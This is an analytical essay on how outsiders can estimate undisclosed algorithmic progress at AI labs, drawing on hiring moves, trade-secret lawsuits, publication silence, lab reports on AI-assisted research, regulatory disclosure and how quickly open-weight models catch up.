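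Even if the tenfold gain is accurate, Meta's recruits may not have brought it from OpenAI or Google. Everyone's methods had improved in the year since Maverick, and Maverick may have been an unusually poor starting point. The table divides the tenfold gain by each of three yearly rates given earlier for the whole field.

| Field's gain over the year | Left over if Maverick was as efficient as its peers | Left over if Maverick was half as efficient |
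|---|---|---|
| 3.4x | 2.9x | 1.5x |
| 6x | 1.7x | 0.8x |
| 16x | 0.6x | 0.3x |

A value below 1 means that Meta gained less over the year than its competitors did, which leaves no extra gain to attribute to secrets. The top row is the fairest comparison, because the 3.4x rate excludes reasoning models and Meta's figure excludes reasoning training. "Over an order of magnitude" could mean more than ten, which would raise every entry. Still, any contribution from imported methods seems closer to a factor of one to three than to a factor of ten.

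Maverick may have been a weak baseline. Meta scrapped its whole training system right afterwards, which companies rarely do with one that works well. Its previous large model, Llama 3.1 405B, also had a reputation for inefficiency. And Meta partly distilled Maverick from a much larger model, Behemoth, and may not have counted Behemoth's compute in Maverick's total. But Maverick's own training run was modest by 2025 standards, so its low score is partly due to limited compute rather than poor training methods.

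Published methods could also account for a good part of the gain. In February 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot published evidence that an optimiser called Muon needed about half as much training compute as the standard one. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta adopted it. *Life After Llama* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and methods among the details Meta did not disclose.

Meta's announcement also says its recipe is "significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison", which is more suggestive of private knowledge. Closed labs rarely let outsiders use their base models (models that have been through pre-training only), so the comparison is presumably with open-weight ones. If the claim is true, Meta had gone beyond what most public developers had achieved, and a weak starting point can't explain that. But its team could have developed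 the improvements itself, or bought better data, as Meta owned nearly half of a company that specialises in training data.

New employees also bring skill, which is hard to separate from secrets even in principle. A researcher who has run a dozen large training runs can spot a failing one early and knows which small experiments to trust. Meta gained many such researchers at once, along with more compute for experiments. It would probably have improved even if they had remembered nothing confidential from their old jobs.

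Muse Spark's weaknesses also count slightly against the idea that Meta acquired a complete recipe from its rivals. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work tasks, it scored 1,427, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676 and Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,648. The recruits may not have worked on such tasks, or may have left before their old employers got good at them. Knowledge from July 2025 was nine months old when Muse Spark appeared.

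### What xAI accused OpenAI of taking

Lawsuits should be a better source than hiring counts, since a plaintiff has to say what the employee took. xAI sued OpenAI after eight engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It accused two former employees of taking source code. One of them, Xuechen Li, allegedly uploaded xAI's entire code base to a personal cloud account. xAI also accused OpenAI of using targeted hiring to get secrets about xAI's data centres, which would be valuable but have little to do with algorithms.

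Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. The new version rested on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed he had disclosed its reinforcement-learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4. According to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI said OpenAI wanted the techniques because it was "lagging" in these areas and knew its next ChatGPT update couldn't compete on complex reasoning.

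Lin dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend it. *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that she held that asking a recruit about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. Even if Li revealed secrets, xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received them, which isn't enough under federal law. OpenAI then asked for about $1 million in legal fees. *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge refused on 30 September because xAI's allegations fell short but were not "objectively specious". xAI has appealed, according to *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times Australia).

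The rulings concern what xAI had to allege, so they don't establish whether any method reached OpenAI. It is unlikely that much reached OpenAI through Li, because xAI obtained a court order that kept him from taking the job, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. The claim that OpenAI was behind is also doubtful. If the next ChatGPT update was GPT-5, it roughly matched Grok 4 with far less compute, and xAI had an incentive to describe its own methods as superior because it was suing OpenAI.

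A court that accepted such a case would still have to decide whether a stolen method had affected a finished model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that this is difficult because even the developers can't trace a model's abilities back to particular training choices. The law firm suggests inferring use of a stolen method from how quickly a company developed its technology, as a court did in 2019 in a dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a WeRide employee left, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, as the allegedly stolen code required.

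Outsiders could use the same test on AI labs, but the result would rarely be clear. Meta's nine months are not implausibly short, particularly since several labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1. A lab would look suspicious if it matched a rival's unpublished result within weeks of hiring the researchers who produced it, and if its model shared some odd detail with the rival's.

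Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, contains much more specific allegations, including that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. These allegations are unproven, and they concern devices, not language models. Companies filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024. This rise is also weak evidence of leaks, because employers who can't enforce non-competes have few other ways to respond when staff leave.

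### Pay, start-ups and returns

A $200 million package could just as well be payment for a researcher's good judgement as for a secret. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a researcher who makes that spending 4% more productive is worth $200 million a year. Meta may also have paid to show that it was serious, or to slow down a competitor.

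The high pay Meta offered suggests that knowledge was flowing to it from OpenAI. Meta had just released a disappointing model and had to pay extraordinary sums to attract people from OpenAI, so they probably weren't moving because they thought Meta's methods were better. But when a Chinese researcher joins an American lab, outsiders can't tell whether the attraction was the pay, the compute or the science. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

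Shares complicate this further. Employees usually receive them over several years and lose any unvested shares if they leave, so departures can cluster around vesting dates for reasons unrelated to research. DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, along with low morale and frustration about Google's position. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic went public in November 2026. Someone who joined that summer was betting on the company's value, which depends on customers and compute as well as secret methods.

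Researchers who leave to found companies might be taking an idea that their employer wouldn't pursue. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing systems, had already founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion. These founders' decision to compete with far less compute is modest evidence that they didn't believe Google had a large secret lead that would keep growing. The evidence is only modest because investors were offering enormous sums, and several DeepMind veterans disliked the shift from open-ended research to products. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that 29 such start-up labs raised $23 billion in two years, while fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

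Researchers who return to a former employer seem especially informative because they have seen both labs from the inside, but they may return for reasons other than better methods. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost seven people from late 2025 onwards, four of them to OpenAI. Those four may have found that OpenAI's methods were still better. They could also have thought the two labs' methods were equally good and preferred OpenAI's salaries and computers. Fortune (2026) points out that young labs struggle to match the cash packages of larger ones and that their shares may seem riskier.

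Some of the best-informed people leave because of disagreements about safety. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, made the same move in May 2026 and left Anthropic four months later. The Chinese newsletter article *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) reports that he was frightened by what he expected the next one or two generations of models to be able to do. This is evidence that an insider expected rapid progress, but it doesn't show whether he expected it to come from new methods or more compute. The article also says that companies may require leavers to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, so the reasons people give in public may be incomplete.

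Moves would be most useful as a signal if they changed before a lab's results did. Anthropic's record gives little reason to expect this. In 2025, well before Mythos Preview, it was already attracting far more people from rivals than it lost, so its popularity did not help predict when the jump in its results would come. Andrej Karpathy joined its pre-training team in May 2026 and Jumper followed in June, but by then Anthropic had announced the model and its scores were public.

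## What labs say and what they leave out

A lab's publications are another source of evidence, and sometimes the missing ones matter most. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, and they announced it in a note in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov went to a university library to see how physicists abroad had responded, and found no response. The leading Western nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, which had filled the journals two years earlier. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

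Flyorov was right, since American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission. He could infer from their silence that a project existed, but not how the bomb would work or how far the Americans had got. Soviet intelligence already had British documents on the subject, so Stalin's government didn't have to rely on his reasoning.

Outsiders could study the finished Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s. Its security depended on fixed tables of numbers, and IBM didn't fully explain how it had chosen them. Critics suspected a deliberate weakness because the US National Security Agency had been involved in the design. In the late 1980s Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that recovers the key by tracing how small changes in the input affect the output. DES resisted it surprisingly well, though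 small changes to the design would have made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it.

The secret lasted about fifteen years. The NSA hardly ever published anything, so outsiders could infer nothing from its silence. They noticed that the tables were odd, but many took this for sabotage, and they could recognise the real explanation only after rediscovering the attack. Someone who notices that a closed model is unusually good for its price is in a similar position.

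### How much silence is worth

The difference between the two cases can be put as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable silence is with and without a breakthrough:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence given a breakthrough) / P(silence without one)

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1:4, or a 20% chance, that a group has made a breakthrough. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

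| | Silence given a breakthrough | Silence without one | Ratio | Odds after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who normally publish | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 4.5:1 (82%) |
| A lab that rarely publishes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1:3.9 (about 20.5%) |

Flyorov's case was close to the first row. For a lab in the second row, silence is almost no evidence of a breakthrough, and publication would be more informative. If the lab published its methods, the likelihood ratio would be 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the odds of a breakthrough would fall from 1:4 to 1:10. Counting many unpublished papers doesn't help much either, because a single company policy can explain all of them.

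### How the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the compute. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave none of these, nor the architecture, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons, but it did disclose that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A lab that can do this reliably can test new methods with little compute, so the statement was informative even without the details.

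Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

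A six-month embargo can produce only a limited lead. Suppose DeepMind's methods improved by 3.4x a year, the MIT regression's rate for the whole field, and everyone else learned of each improvement six months late. DeepMind would stay ahead by the square root of 3.4, or about 1.8x. The lead from papers it never releases has no such limit, and outsiders don't know how many of those papers there are.

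Labs also hold back papers that contain no breakthrough. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind had blocked work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A lab may therefore withhold a paper because it contains a bad result or would start a dispute with a competitor.

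Two releases from spring 2025 show that a missing or late report is not a reliable sign of hidden progress. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with its model card and report for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models available, but Llama 4 disappointed most reviewers, so an outsider who inferred hidden progress would have been badly wrong about Meta.

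*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an academic attempt to measure how much developers disclose, gives them an average score of 40 out of 100. The average was 58 the year before, but new questions and newly included companies make the two years hard to compare. The topics developers disclose least about include training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how the models affect the economy.

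Disclosure also varies with the type of business. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" topics, which cover the resources used to build a model. Corporate customers may insist on knowing where a model's data came from. The pattern suggests that a company's silence about data and compute depends heavily on who its customers are and how much it values openness, and can be explained without secret discoveries.

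Uninformative model cards are now expected from the leading closed labs. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. These omissions provide almost no evidence about Anthropic's methods, because the company would have withheld the same details for an ordinary model.

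A change in what a lab withholds can be more useful, particularly if it affects only one topic. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Users of its earlier chat models could read everything the model wrote. The change suggested that OpenAI thought rivals could learn something from the hidden text, presumably by training on it. But OpenAI had already announced that it used reinforcement learning to produce this reasoning, so outsiders learned more from the announcement than from the concealment.

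### Amodei's compute multipliers

Labs do sometimes give numbers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that every frontier company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. Small ones of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x are rare. He guesses that the yearly total is about 4x.

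If the gains multiply without overlap, two medium discoveries or seven to eight small ones are enough to reach 4x, and a single 10x discovery equals 20 months of progress. In practice, a lab would probably need more discoveries, because improvements often overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Josephson got a combined 3.5x from three published methods, an average of about 1.5x each, so multipliers of the size Amodei describes are plausible.

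A lab can have many undisclosed methods and still have no lead over its closest rivals if every leading company keeps finding efficiency improvements. For example, two labs might each have methods 5x more efficient than the best published ones. They would be level with each other whether they had made the same discoveries or different ones of equal value.

The 4x figure is hard to interpret. Amodei says the rate has probably risen a lot since his team estimated 1.68x a year in 2020. The 1.68x figure matches the AlexNet result described earlier, a halving every 16 months, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from comparing image classifiers with language models. Amodei notes that the 1.68x left out hardware, and it is unclear whether his 4x includes it. If it does, and chips give 30% more performance per dollar each year, better methods account for 4/1.3, or about 3.1x a year.

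He uses the figure to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was no surprise. He estimates that a year of normal progress makes the same performance 3 to 4 times cheaper, and that V3 was also about 2x behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. A training cost about 8 times lower than theirs would therefore be on trend. He concludes that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

His own dates make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. He describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, training costs would fall 2.2x to 3.2x over that interval, or 4.5x to 6.3x after allowing for V3's weaker performance, not 8x. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between 3x and 8x less. So V3 looks roughly on trend, which is enough to support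 his main argument.

Amodei had a reason to choose a high number, because he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a high background rate of progress helps make DeepSeek look ordinary. But 4x is well within the range of independent estimates. His more specific statements are probably stronger evidence. He says Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If true, this would rule out distillation as an explanation for that model's efficiency, and many current and former employees would know if the claim were false.

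### Reports on AI-assisted research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems were doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Fortune (2026) highlighted two of the figures from June. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

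Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily produce eight times as much progress. If AI speeds up only one part of the work, the parts that stay slow limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's Law describes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The code may also be longer or less useful than what people wrote before.

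In September Anthropic introduced an index meant to cover all of its AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement. In August Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records to build the index.

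These shares are compatible with very different speed-ups. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as much work. If the 64% or so at level 3 also took half as long, the figure would be 1/(0.32 + 0.10), or 2.4 times. Neither calculation includes the time researchers spend waiting for chips to become free or for experiments to finish.

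OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Ranked by agent usage, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An eight-hour agent run counts as a full workday even if a person could do the same task in an hour.

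OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

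Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. These declines are some of the better evidence because nobody set up the channel or the sessions to measure AI progress, so they are less likely to reflect an effort to look good. They suggest that agents save researchers time on troubleshooting, but they don't show how much better the models become as a result.

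### From research speed to better methods

Neither company gives a compute-equivalent gain for its own methods in these reports. Meta claimed that its new recipe was ten times as efficient while keeping the recipe private, so the two companies could have published a similar figure and chose not to.

A rough conversion is possible for anyone willing to assume that methods improve in proportion to research speed. If methods would normally improve by a factor of g in a year, and research runs s times as fast, the yearly gain becomes

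g^s

With g at 3.4 and s at 2, the yearly gain is 3.4², or about 11.6x. A rival that stayed at the normal pace would fall behind by a further 3.4x each year. If the rival's agents were equally useful, neither lab would gain on the other.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This statement is more useful than the share of code Claude writes, because it addresses the speed of research directly. It is still a judgement, and people are poor at judging how much time a tool saves them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's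 argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

The educational website Globaia reports that METR took a closer look at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Globaia gives a figure of about twice the normal pace of progress, in connection with well-specified tasks. If that summary is accurate, it is the best evidence so far on the speed of a closed lab, because an outside organisation had access to models the public hasn't seen. But reinforcement learning helps most on well-specified tasks, and a faster pace could come partly from more compute. In that case, the 11.6x above would overestimate the gain from methods.

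Company reports can also contain useful numbers that have little to do with their main subject. In explaining its safety measures, OpenAI says that restrictions on Astra-class models from 7 August led to a further 59.2% fall in the chips allocated to them over the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class work had A chips before the cut and other work had B, then

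0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had roughly a quarter of the chips in these reinforcement-learning workloads. Earlier restrictions had already disrupted that work, so the share may have been higher in a normal month. Still, closed labs almost never disclose how they divide compute between models, and here the answer follows from three percentages.

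Regular reports would make later silence more informative. According to Mint, Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and OpenAI says it will continue to report on its progress while protecting proprietary information. Again for illustration, suppose a lab that had published such figures for years would stop with probability 0.5 after a breakthrough and 0.1 otherwise. If the odds of a breakthrough were 1:4 beforehand, stopping would raise them to 5:4. An analyst would first have to consider more ordinary reasons for stopping, such as legal advice, a security incident or a disappointing quarter.

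### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hold back

Labs have several audiences with different interests. Investors like evidence that a company's progress is speeding up, and Fortune notes that Anthropic published its June account while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Researchers choosing an employer may be attracted to a lab where staff can use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a day. Potential customers for a coding tool will be impressed that its developer uses it for most of its own code.

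Competition and regulation give labs reasons to disclose less. If a competitor learns that a lab has made a tenfold gain, it knows such a gain is possible, and that alone may justify an expensive search for it. Regulators may impose new requirements on a company that reports rapid automation of its research. Anthropic's own safety policy also treats this kind of research acceleration as a danger sign, so the company has reason to be cautious about announcing that its research has doubled in speed.

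These pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different statements. Publishing the share of code that Claude writes is good publicity and gives rivals no information about how to train a model. Describing a new training method would also impress investors, but the lab could lose its advantage. We should therefore expect labs to publish many figures about how they use AI and very few about how their methods have improved, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done this. Anthropic's refusal to explain the advance behind Mythos Preview fits the pattern.

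Warnings about danger are also weak evidence of a technical lead. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company published its research figures. A lab might issue such a warning because it had seen alarming progress internally, because it wanted to preserve its position, or because its scientists were worried about the whole industry without having made any special discovery.

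Some commitments make selective reporting harder. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to publish more detail about how AI tools had sped up its work. Anthropic made the promise before it had the September results, so its decision to publish them is less likely to have depended on whether they were flattering. Anthropic still chose what to measure and, by its own account, used its own models to rate the work. Legal liability for its IPO filing is a stronger safeguard, but the relevant statements in the filing are about costs and margins and relate only indirectly to methods.

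### What regulators can see

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some governments have the power to obtain more information in confidence.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, main design choices, data and training compute. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training compute meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk.

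With that documentation, an official could calculate a model's compute-equivalent gain from its true compute and avoid most of the guesswork described so far. To find out how much of the gain was undisclosed progress, the official would need the same information about competitors. The AI Office is one of the few bodies that could request it from all of them.

The public sees much less, because officials must protect trade secrets. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. Readers could learn little about a new model's compute from its presence on that list, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was already twice the threshold. The duties also apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a lab may be able to use a model internally for some time before having to document it for the AI Office.

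California's frontier AI law partly fills that gap. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency-services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries could alert officials to a powerful unreleased model, but they don't have to explain how the developer built it.

Independent evaluators might learn more if they worked inside a lab. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. They could check a claimed gain against the lab's real compute figures and its failed experiments. If Anthropic let them publish only the size of the gain, outsiders would get the number they have been trying to estimate, and rivals would learn little about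 the method behind it.

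## How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals can try to match a lab's released model even when the lab doesn't publish its methods. Suppose a lab releases a model in January that scores 70 on some test, and in June a rival releases one that also scores 70 and used no more compute. By June, the rival's methods were at least as good on that test as the leader's had been in January, whether they came from a paper, a new employee or the rival's own experiments. The leader's advantage on that result therefore lasted at most five months after release. If the rival used ten times as much compute, the match is much weaker evidence that its methods caught up, because the extra compute may explain the score.

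The delay doesn't limit how large the lead is. A method with a 10x gain and one with a 1.2x gain would both look like five-month leads if rivals matched each in five months. The leader may also have moved on in the meantime. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. By then Claude Fable 5 scored 60. A lab that finds a new method every few months can stay ahead permanently even if rivals soon match each one.

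The delay also doesn't include the time before release. If the early press reports about Q* described the method behind o1, OpenAI had that method by November 2023, ten months before anyone outside could use it. A rival that matched o1 four months after its release would have been fourteen months behind. Outsiders can't measure a delay at all for a model that a lab never releases.

### Reasoning models and protein folding

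DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, so DeepSeek seems to have reached a similar level with a tenth of the compute.

The compute comparison is weak evidence about which lab had better methods for teaching a model to reason. Most of the speculative o1 figure is GPT-4o's assumed compute, and most of R1's is V3's pre-training, so the tenfold gap is mainly between two base models. If the o1 figure is as uncertain as the "Speculative" entries in Epoch AI's database, R1 could have used anything from three times o1's compute to a three-hundredth of it.

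The timing is better evidence. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, and Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. That is hearsay, but he finds it believable. OpenAI helped its rivals by showing that the approach worked and relied on reinforcement learning. But it hid o1's chain of thought, which made the reasoning hard to copy, so R1 is a fairer test of rediscovery than most later cases.

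A long delay can reflect a shortage of compute rather than a well-kept secret. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and the one that finally did, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, used an unusually large amount of compute. Few open developers could afford a training run of that size in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, could add reasoning training to a base model it already had.

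The same essay by Ho describes an older case outside language models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a competition in predicting protein structures in late 2020. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing only the general outline of DeepMind's design. Its average score on the competition's proteins was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, so it fell short of a perfect score by twice as much. (Ho read both values off a chart.)

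Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21. At 30% utilisation, his figure implies a top speed of about 31 trillion operations a second for each of the team's V100 chips, which is the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. The chip's specialised matrix units are about four times as fast, so if the team used those at the same utilisation, the total would be about 5.8 × 10^21, nearly twice AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind published its full method on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the rest of the gap.

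### The lag of open-weight models

A catch-up time based on a single case depends on which follower the analyst picks. Epoch AI instead measures the average delay before open-weight models reach the level of the best models. It put this delay at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates both models' ECI each time. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

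This rule is lenient, and noisier scores make followers look closer. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier. Under the strict rule, K2.6 is at least five months behind. The lenient rule counts it as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro if the 1.9-point difference isn't significant, which makes its lag shorter.

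The average gap in capability was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. The October study found a gap of 7 points, but the two figures aren't comparable because the scale changed between them. In October, Epoch AI described 7 points as about the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart on the May scale.

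The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results have a different bias, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may serve them badly. Epoch AI also leaves out closed models without enough public scores, and labs don't always release their best models.

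The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier at computer hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

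In a harder test, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model at hacking even when new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

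AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It warns that the comparison can't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps it saw from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By October the gap looked a little wider again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on a cyber version of the ECI, and by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly that few developers are likely to have trained for.

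| Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2023 to October 2025 | Best on each day | 3 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| AISI's internal cyber tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 4–5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
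| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Matching the answers without the method

All of these comparisons assume that a follower that matches a leader's results has found methods about as good. Distillation breaks that assumption because it lets a follower match many of a stronger model's scores while the methods behind that model stay secret.

DeepSeek showed how well this works when it used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Ho gives the results.

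| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 36% on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond it scored not far above chance. An outsider who looked only at MATH would conclude that a tiny model had nearly caught up.

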